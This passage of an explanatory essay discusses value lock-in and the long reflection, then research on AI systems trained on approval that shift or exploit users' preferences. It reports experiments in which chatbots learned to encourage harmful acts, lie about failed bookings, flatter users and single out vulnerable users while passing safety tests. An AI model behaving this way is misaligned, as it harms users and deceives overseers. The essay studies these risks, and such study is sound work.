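Hanson therefore fears that cultural drift is maladaptive, meaning that it makes a culture less able to survive and grow. This is consistent with his earlier view, since he can deny past generations a veto and still fear that a society will undermine itself. But survival is a different standard from either our values or our descendants', and a cruel culture may survive for a very long time.

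### How values could stop changing

Value lock-in means that one set of values controls the future for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any mental work people can, would make this possible. They argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue a detailed set of values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They define global value lock-in as a situation where powerful actors might once have ended up with many different values, but now all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it.

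In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes how a dominant government might train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it power over the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. Whenever later versions had learned enough that their aims might have shifted, the government could reload the original and check the later versions against it. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

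Rulers have never been able to make their values permanent, because they die and cannot determine their successors' values. AGI could remove both limits. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies. A future regime might not need secret police, because it could create citizens who sincerely supported it. Values have constantly changed in the past, but MacAskill thinks this is weak evidence that they always will, just as a spinning roulette wheel does not show that the ball will never settle.

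Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill does not distinguish between two ways values might stop changing. One power might take over and impose its values, or competition might gradually make the most successful values universal. Hanson doubts that any single AI system will suddenly take over the world. He also points out that immortality does not keep values stable, since nations and companies outlast their members but still change a great deal, and programmers keep rewriting software even though it does not age. This is a good objection to relying on long life, but the government in MacAskill's example also checks each new version against a stored original. The harder problem may be that the original would have to judge situations its makers never imagined.

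Even partial lock-in can matter. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in the series, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that early events may have lasting effects but finds no evidence that we can predict whether those effects will be good. Suppose the future will be worth either 1 or 0, and a fair coin toss this century will settle which. The toss removes all uncertainty, but nobody can improve the average of 0.5 without a way to influence the coin.

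### Why a pleasant future might miss most of what matters

MacAskill thinks improving the future humanity will have if it survives is worth a great deal of effort. For illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the future will be worth 10 per cent of the best one feasible. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. The result depends heavily on the assumed 10 per cent.

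MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend this low figure by imagining a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, with little animal suffering. They argue that it might still miss most of what matters, because its people might mistreat digital minds, or fill the world with bliss when knowledge and friendship mattered more. They think it may help to treat the value of a future as the product of many factors. With five factors, each at 80 per cent of its best level, the future is worth 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent of the best possible. If four are perfect and the fifth is at 10 per cent, it is worth 10 per cent, although the factors average 82 per cent.

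On this view, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. But this conclusion depends on multiplying the scores for each factor. If the scores were averaged instead, a future that scored 80 per cent on all five factors would be worth 80 per cent of the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. It implies that we should prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the view.

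In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people might hit a narrow target by aiming for it. They are doubtful, partly because present agreement may be shallow. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, which help with almost any aim. Once everybody has both, people who value pleasure and people who value getting what they want may favour very different lives, and the gap may widen as each group pursues its aim further. Past progress is limited evidence too, because it often depended on mistreated people speaking up for themselves, which animals such as chickens cannot do. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. This figure is a considered guess, and MacAskill's earlier estimate was less than 1 per cent.

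Readers who do not believe in moral truths can still follow this argument. MacAskill suggests that they replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. The target is then their idealised preferences, not their present ones. If that target is narrow, our own values have probably missed it too.

### Protecting reflection and not its present results

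This is why MacAskill does not want to lock in today's values, even good ones. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make extinction and other permanent catastrophes very unlikely, then spend a long time working out what it wants, and only then try to achieve its potential. He calls the middle stage the long reflection. According to the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), this stage might last tens of thousands of years and come before any irreversible decision, such as spreading to the stars. MacAskill has suggested it might last perhaps a million years.

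In *Better Futures*, MacAskill describes a broader goal he calls "viatopia", a society able to guide itself towards the best futures without yet knowing what they are. It would face little risk of catastrophe, allow many moral views to flourish and keep its options open. The long reflection is one form it could take.

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a similar idea for AI, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. The AI would predict the result of thinking that people would do themselves in a long reflection. The proposal extends idealised preferences to everyone at once, so it is open to the same doubts about whether one mind can compare very different lives. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that reflection makes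 people's views diverge, the AI might also find few wishes in common.

Hanson thinks the long reflection could itself cause lock-in. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, he observes that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices rather than one great decision. Preventing it for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People would get used to a static society of debate and might come to see it as ideal. If any small group could veto ending the debate, it might never end. Ord wants only minimal binding international rules, but it is hard to see how these could stop ordinary irreversible change.

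*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress might make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. Elizabeth Anderson's work on abolition supports this worry. If people learn which principles are sound by living by them, a society that only discusses them will learn slowly. Delaying a few identifiable steps, such as claims to other star systems, would avoid much of the difficulty. Hanson grants that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But a shorter list of forbidden steps leaves more room for the drift that the long reflection is supposed to prevent.

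### What leaving values open is worth

Suppose people could lock in their present values and get a future worth 0.5 for certain, on a scale where 1 is the best. If they leave values open, they have a probability p of getting a future worth 1.0, and otherwise get one worth 0.2. Leaving values open is then worth

1.0 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

on average. This is more than 0.5 if p is more than 0.375, so openness can be the better bet even when values are more likely to change for the worse than for the better.

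The threshold for p depends on the other scores. If the bad outcome involved enormous suffering and scored −1, p would have to exceed 0.75. If the target were so narrow that lock-in scored 0.1 and the bad outcome 0.02, p would only have to exceed about 0.08. MacAskill's argument can therefore favour openness even if it implies that a great future is unlikely, because it also implies a lower score for locking in our own values.

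These scores must all be assigned from some standpoint, and the answer changes with the standpoint. The numbers in the first two rows below are illustrative.

| Standard | Lock-in | Open, values change well | Open, values change badly | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present values as they stand | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Lock-in, whatever p is |
| The people living in each future | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |
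| What present people would value after reflection they endorse | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Openness if p > 0.375 |
| A standard independent of preferences | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Openness if p > 0.375 |

If we judge the future by our present values as they stand, a future governed by those values would hardly score as low as 0.5, though it might lose a little through bad luck or poor planning. A future whose people had come to care about other things would score badly, however carefully they had thought. If the people living in each future do the scoring, everyone may be satisfied, including people raised to love the locked-in values, so this approval gives nobody a reason to prefer one future over another.

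The chance to learn better ways of serving present values is a reason to leave methods and beliefs open, but not the values themselves. A government could lock in its aims and still let its scientists and advisers learn, as the AGI with the constitution would.

The case for leaving values themselves open needs one of two further supports. The people choosing may have a meta-preference for reflection, meaning that they want their values to change if careful thought supports the change. Or there may be a standard independent of preferences that later people could come closer to meeting. Either could justify the 1.0, but neither gives a value for p. Someone who trusts reflection still has to show that it will guide the change, rather than propaganda or competition, and someone who believes in moral truths has to show that people tend to discover them.

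### People who do not want their values left open

The meta-preference for reflection is far from universal. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Eric Schliesser (2023) objects on political grounds to a passage in which MacAskill says that, if some lock-in is unavoidable, we should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values. MacAskill adds that it would be better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, and to assure everyone of this, so that nobody races to lock in their own values first. Schliesser does not doubt MacAskill's good intentions, but he says that MacAskill and his movement are presuming to act as part-legislators for humanity when neither the living nor the unborn have authorized them.

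Schliesser thinks MacAskill gives too little attention to conscience. People suffer badly when others force them to serve ends they find repugnant, and they often respond with indignation and political resistance. Preserving many values so that none wins too early is also different from accepting that deep moral disagreement will last, which means tolerating closed-minded people who want no moral experiments at all.

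A woman might believe that her scripture contains the final truth about how to live, and not want her descendants to spend ten thousand years reconsidering it. She would think a society that encouraged them to do so was already heading toward the 0.2 outcome, so the calculation gives her no reason to support such a society.

People who do not yet exist cannot consent to our shaping the future, or to our leaving it alone. This answers Schliesser's complaint about the unborn but not about the living, who can give or refuse consent. MacAskill's hopes for compromise between moral views offer a better reply, since the believer might accept a settlement that let her community keep its way of life. But she may also care what happens outside her community, and then any settlement would require her to tolerate things she thinks deeply wrong.

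### Choosing who will do the judging

People's choices also affect, often unintentionally, who will exist to judge the outcome. A new railway or a war changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the population is made up of different people than it would otherwise have been. The people living in the valley's city might be former farmers whose tastes have changed, or people who would never have been born if the valley had stayed farmland. In the second case, their rating of 9 out of 10 does not show that the city made anyone better off than they would otherwise have been.

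Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Hanson sometimes describes attempts to influence descendants' values as brainwashing, but nobody brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith still feels some unease about the person who moved the boulder. Sally would have objected if she had existed, and Bill's gratitude is no better evidence than hers would have been if nobody had diverted the boulder.

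It is hard simply to defer to our descendants, because which descendants we would be deferring to depends partly on what we do. If the best future is the one whose inhabitants are most satisfied, we could reach it by creating people who are satisfied with anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider digital minds that never complain and sincerely enjoy their servitude. They think creating such minds might still be wrong, even though the minds would never say so and their owners might not want to.

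## Why might an AI system trained to satisfy preferences also change them?

An AI system can make people easier to satisfy without anyone planning it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later orders for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant ignores her request and supports her fast-food habit, and Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

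### How training can reward influence

Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes actions followed by high rewards more likely. After many rounds, the system has a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that produces a high total reward. The reward may be a click for a video recommender, while for a chatbot it often comes from a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

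The reward rises when the system serves people better, but also when people become easier to please, and the training procedure does not distinguish between the two. A recommender that finds the right videos for football fans may get as many clicks as one that turns its viewers into football fans. The system can learn to change preferences without being programmed to, if it happens to do so during training and receives a higher reward.

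Most training methods assume that a person's reward function, the rule that scores each outcome, stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step, and extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process with five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the person.
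- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, written θ, includes whatever affects how they score outcomes.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T, the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
- R_θ, a reward function for each θ, which scores any step from that cognitive state's point of view.

A cognitive state θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning reward functions from human feedback cannot reliably separate them. A change in θ may therefore be a change in values, or it may only reflect new information or a temporary condition such as having just eaten.

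Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best-scoring policy influences the person, even if only as a side effect of earning reward in some other way.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the system then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original state. Bob scores each action as follows.

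| Bob's cognitive state | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose training adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, using whatever cognitive state he is in when the system acts. The number of steps it counts is the planning horizon, H. Leaving him alone throughout earns 10H. If the system shows him conspiracy theories every time, the original Bob scores the first step at −100, and the conspiracy theorist scores each later step at +100. The total is

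−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200

| Horizon (H) | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the best-scoring policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted. This policy scores 110 points less than leaving him alone in the first step but 90 points more in each later step, so it is 70 points ahead after three steps.

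Bob's original reward function and the one he would have as a conspiracy theorist rank the two policies in opposite order over the whole period. The original function assigns 10H to leaving him alone throughout and −100H to showing him the theories, while the conspiracy theorist's assigns −100H and +100H respectively. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could have. Someone therefore has to decide which of those functions should count.

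A defender of adding up Bob's scores could answer that if the scores are right, converting him is better, and that if this seems wrong, the original Bob should have objected more strongly. Over ten steps, he could prevent his conversion by scoring the first showing below −800. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep countering each other with more extreme scores indefinitely.

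The sum also relies on a common scale for the two Bobs, which preferences alone do not provide. Carroll and colleagues give another example of this problem. A person in one cognitive state scores inaction by the system at 5 and being influenced by it at 0. Influence moves them to a second state, in which they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction in both states. Yet over three steps, influencing them twice and then stopping gives a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while never influencing them gives 15. A system that maximizes the total would therefore influence them, because scores are higher in the second state.

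The table of scores for Bob's case also fits Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has the energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more of them. A formula that discounts the conspiracy theorist's scores would also discount the later Diana's. Many people would side with the original Bob and the later Diana, but no formula that uses only the scores and the way they change can agree with both judgements, because the two cases are mathematically identical. Treating Bob and Diana differently requires further information, such as whether the influence worked by deception.

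### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might give a system. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t, and Σ is the sum over all steps. The person starts in state θ₀, is in θₜ at step t, and ends in θ_H.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it seems reasonable | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
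| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The self living through each moment should judge it | Converts Bob if H is 3 or more |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even if H is 1 |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | If later preferences do not count, there seems no reason to alter them | Can trap people in their first preferences, and can still change them |
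| Natural-shifts reward | Σ r(θ, t), averaged over the states θ the person would probably be in at step t without the system | Allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Cannot aim for anything better than those changes, and can still influence people |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which θ develops as it would without the system | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out helpful influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
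| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the present step alone | A system that ignores the future has no use for changing people | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t), where θ* is a state chosen as the correct one | If one set of preferences is right, the system should serve it | Somebody must choose θ*, and serving it can still move people away from it |
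| ParetoUD | No total. It accepts a policy if every reachable θ scores it at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy is higher for one θ and at least as high for the rest | No self does worse than if the system did not exist | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Initial reward uses the person's present standpoint, as the top row of the valley's table did. Final reward uses the standpoint of whoever the person becomes, and it constrains the system least. With a single step, showing Bob the theories scores +100 because he judges it after becoming a conspiracy theorist, while leaving him alone scores +10. For privileged reward, θ* could be the person's idealised preferences, and Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition as an example.

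ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, resembles von Weizsäcker's test of approval before and after a change, but it takes into account every cognitive state the person could reach. It needs no common scale because each self compares only its own scores. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, since showing him any of the theories leaves the original Bob worse off by his own scores. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from such results that a cautious rule like this becomes trivial unless developers also decide how to evaluate changes in preference.

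That is true for Bob but not in every case. Taylor, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, cannot choose between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every possible Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career, but gives no reason to pick one over the other. The rule is nearly useless unless a person's possible selves agree on something, such as what to avoid.

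### Why serving initial preferences is not a safe default

Initial reward gives a system no credit for making a person easier to satisfy. This works for Bob if he starts out in his original state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the system earns +100 for each theory it shows him. If some chance event then restored his original outlook, the best-scoring policy would be to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, however much he objected.

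Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It resembles value lock-in on a smaller scale, confined to one person's dealings with a system. Their more ordinary example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when developers learn his preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Periodically updating the learned preferences may not help, because a person the system has kept from changing can sincerely report the same preferences again.

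A system that maximizes initial reward, scoring every outcome by a person's initial preferences, can also lead people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't writing, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. The system will still push him into poetry and keep him there, because it doesn't count his later misery.

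The system gets no reward for changing Derek's preferences. They change because the life he rates most highly also changes him. Because his ambition is an ideal rather than a taste, a system can serve it faithfully even while he wishes the system would stop. Natural-shifts reward has the same problem. Without the assistant, Derek would presumably never have become a poet and would have kept his ambition, so that objective uses much the same scores.

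Under real-time reward, the system leaves Derek alone because his unhappiness as a poet counts. Initial reward therefore gives the more appealing result for Bob, while real-time reward does so for Derek. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both errors, but only by having the system do nothing in both cases.

### Short and long horizons

If converting Bob increases the system's reward only from the third step, developers could guard against it by training the system to look no more than two steps ahead. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps, such as gradually teaching someone a new outlook.

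Carroll and colleagues prove that a long horizon creates an influence incentive in finite cases with two reward functions, where nothing happens by chance and the change from the first reward function to the second is permanent. If the system can average a higher score per step after the change than the best it can average without it, then over a long enough horizon every best-scoring real-time policy will cause the change. This holds however much score the system loses by changing the person, because that loss occurs only once while the gain continues.

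But some influence raises scores at first and lowers them later. Suppose a reader gives a news article 3 points and a clickbait headline 5. After clicking on the headline, she trusts the site less and gives everything that follows 1 point. A system that considers only the next score chooses clickbait. Over three steps, clickbait followed by two articles earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while three articles earn 9. A longer horizon therefore removes the incentive to use clickbait early on, though the best policy still uses it at the last step, when there are no later scores to reduce. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

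Lengthening the horizon to deal with clickbait could also let a system learn that building an addictive habit earns even more reward. Shortening it again would bring back the clickbait. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which influence is best for every odd horizon and inaction is best for every even one. Real systems are unlikely to behave like that, but the case shows that no general rule can link the length of the horizon to whether there is an incentive to influence preferences.

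Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by the total viewing time it was likely to lead to in that session. Such a system appears short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time. But if its developers keep retraining it on the sessions its own choices produced, its predictions come to reflect its later recommendations too. Carroll and colleagues argue that if those predictions become accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one trained to plan for the whole session. They add that accurate predictions are hard to achieve in practice and that viewers and videos keep changing, so the effect may be weaker on a real site.

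### Which objective does existing training resemble?

Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to the objectives in their paper. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning match real-time reward most closely, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. At the time of the paper, most recommenders in use optimised only the next response, which resembles myopic reward. If developers first learn a user's preferences and then train a chatbot on long simulated conversations to satisfy them, the method resembles initial reward.

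The standard method for training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is harder to classify. People compare finished replies, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies like the ones people preferred. This resembles final reward if each word or part of a word counts as a step, because the reader judges the reply after it has had its effect, but it resembles myopic reward if each whole reply counts as a step. The label therefore depends more on how the analyst divides up time than on the method itself.

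The matches also depend on three assumptions. The system must be able to work out a person's cognitive state from what it observes, different people's states must change in the same way, and training must cover enough situations and kinds of people. Carroll and colleagues expect that if these assumptions fail, the learned reward would mix the views of many people at many moments. This mixture would be an arbitrary privileged reward that may match nobody's preferences, and it could still give the system incentives to influence people.

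Paid raters usually judge conversations that other people had, so training on their feedback gives the system a direct incentive to influence the raters, not the users. The system may or may not then influence users in the same way. If developers train on feedback from the users themselves, the incentive applies to users directly.

The model also needs a definition of doing nothing. A chatbot can stay silent, but a recommender has to put posts in some order, and no order is obviously neutral. Nor can the model directly express meta-preferences. Alice could say that she wants to go on caring about her health, or that she would welcome a change of mind if she reached it herself, but the reward functions score what happens at each step, not the change from one reward function to another. The examples prove that each objective can fail in some case, but they were not meant to show how often real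 systems fail.

### A chatbot trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would act on such incentives. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. It talked with users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards the replies users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with the updated model.

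They used four settings in which honest or careful replies might earn less approval:

- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it supported them. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
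- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The original model had behaved almost entirely well, apart from some conversations about first-time risks, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so the result was not limited to one small model.

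In the therapy setting, they then made only some users willing to reward harmful advice. Even when these were 2 per cent of all users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful advice and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll (2024) gives the example of Pedro, whose methamphetamine addiction is recorded in the assistant's memory. Such details can help an assistant give better advice, but it can also use them to identify people it can exploit.

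Such targeting is hard to detect. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, the model's test scores improved but its harmful behaviour decreased little.

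They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them, since training still rewarded it for earning approval.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning a model writes down may not be what produces its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about whether the model planned to manipulate users for their own good.

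The experiments give strong evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation when some users reward it, but much weaker evidence that it can change preferences. The therapy chatbot encouraged desires its users already had, and the booking assistant mostly misled people about facts. The undecided users are the most like Bob, because the model influenced what they chose and they later rewarded it for this in their ratings. But the researchers had written the good experience into the simulation, a setup they call unrealistic. None of the simulated users had values that could last beyond a conversation.

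Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real users, which would have been costly and might have been unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the claim that training can reward misleading people, but it concerns people's beliefs, not what they ultimately care about.

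The main experiments covered only one or two exchanges, while converting Bob brings a benefit only after three steps. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Their results therefore support the warning about short horizons more than the warning about long ones, where a system would have time to change a person first and receive the approval later.

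## Do recommendation algorithms change what people want?

Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots only on simulated users, but recommendation algorithms already choose much of what real people read and watch. They pick and order the posts or videos in each user's feed, mostly by predicting what that user will click on, watch or reply to. Training on these responses can reward an algorithm for changing its users. To test whether feeds change people, researchers have altered feeds at random, usually in studies of politics.

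### Three effects that look alike in a viewing history

Suppose a year after Tom joins a video site, half of what he watches is about cycling. The site may have found a taste he already had, in which case he would have picked the same videos from any large collection. It may have changed what he sees without changing what he wants, because cycling fills his screen and he watches whatever is there. Or the videos may have changed what he wants, so that he now chooses cycling over football when offered both, though a year ago he would have chosen football.

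Tom's viewing history is the same in all three cases. A researcher could tell them apart by giving randomly chosen users a different feed for a while, then offering everyone the same choice of videos. If both groups choose alike, the feed changed only what people saw. A difference would show that the feed changed something in the users, though perhaps only what they knew. Someone who had never come across cycling videos may discover that she would have enjoyed them all along.

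### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). After three months, they compared this group with users who had kept the usual algorithm. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that on Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8 per cent, from an average of 2.6 per cent of the feed, while the share of uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent, from 3.2 per cent.

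Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters). They write that their findings "rule out even modest effects" (quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves*, 2023).

That is a strong conclusion to draw from one kind of change to the feed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists several limits that the researchers suggested. Three months may be too short, and the participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm still influenced what those friends shared. The chronological feed also showed more untrustworthy posts and fewer uncivil ones, and these two changes could have had opposite effects. But a sister experiment made a more specific change, cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a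 third for three months, and also found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

### Changing which posts people see

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension in July and August 2024 to change how many hostile political posts US users saw on X, formerly Twitter, without needing the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and labelled it hostile if it showed at least four. After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more of them for others for a week. Control groups kept their usual feeds, and 1,256 people completed the study.

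Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79), so the true effects could be very small. Anger while scrolling fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second, but emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the experiment. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the participants had very political feeds and were in the most heated phase of an election, so the effect may be smaller at other times.

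Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, including one that moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another that added stories from 95 credible news sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person past about 1 per cent of the population. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one fell by 1.5 degrees.

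After several months, this effect was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The two experiments changed feeds in different ways, but comparing them gives no sign that such effects keep growing. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, and they expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect. They ran their last survey while the new rankings were still in place, so it could not test whether the warmer feelings would last after the rankings ended. Feeling warmer towards opponents also doesn't mean wanting a different society, and the researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy with the other side.

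### Why turning an algorithm on can matter more than turning it off

If an algorithm changes people when they first use it, an experiment that turns it off years later may find no effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who had to switch feeds and those who kept the same one.

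| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects, although that part of the experiment had about three times as many people (3,759 against 1,206). Turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the attitudes to policy and current news. If attitudes followed a bell curve, this would move an average person past about 5 per cent of the population. Neither change had a significant effect on party loyalty or affective polarization.

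Gauthier and colleagues trace much of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists, and fewer by news organisations, than the chronological feed did. Some users who were new to the algorithm started following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they switched back, because the chronological feed shows posts from everyone a user follows. By the end of the study, conservative accounts would have supplied about 24 per cent of the posts in these users' chronological feeds, compared with about 15 per cent for people who had never switched. Turning off the algorithm therefore does not undo all of its effects. This may also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since their participants had already been using Facebook's and Instagram's algorithmic feeds.

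However, the people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may react differently from other users to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

It is also unclear whether the algorithm changed what these users wanted. Someone who follows a conservative activist may have acquired a new taste or found someone whose posts she would always have liked. The effects came mostly from Republicans and independents, which suggests that many users were already receptive to such posts. Opinions about Trump and Zelensky depend partly on beliefs about what they have done, so a change in those opinions may reflect new beliefs rather than new preferences. The shift in policy priorities comes closest to a change in preference,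 but a user who keeps seeing posts about crime may rank it higher because she thinks there is more of it, even if she cares no more about safety than before.

### Choosing from a different menu

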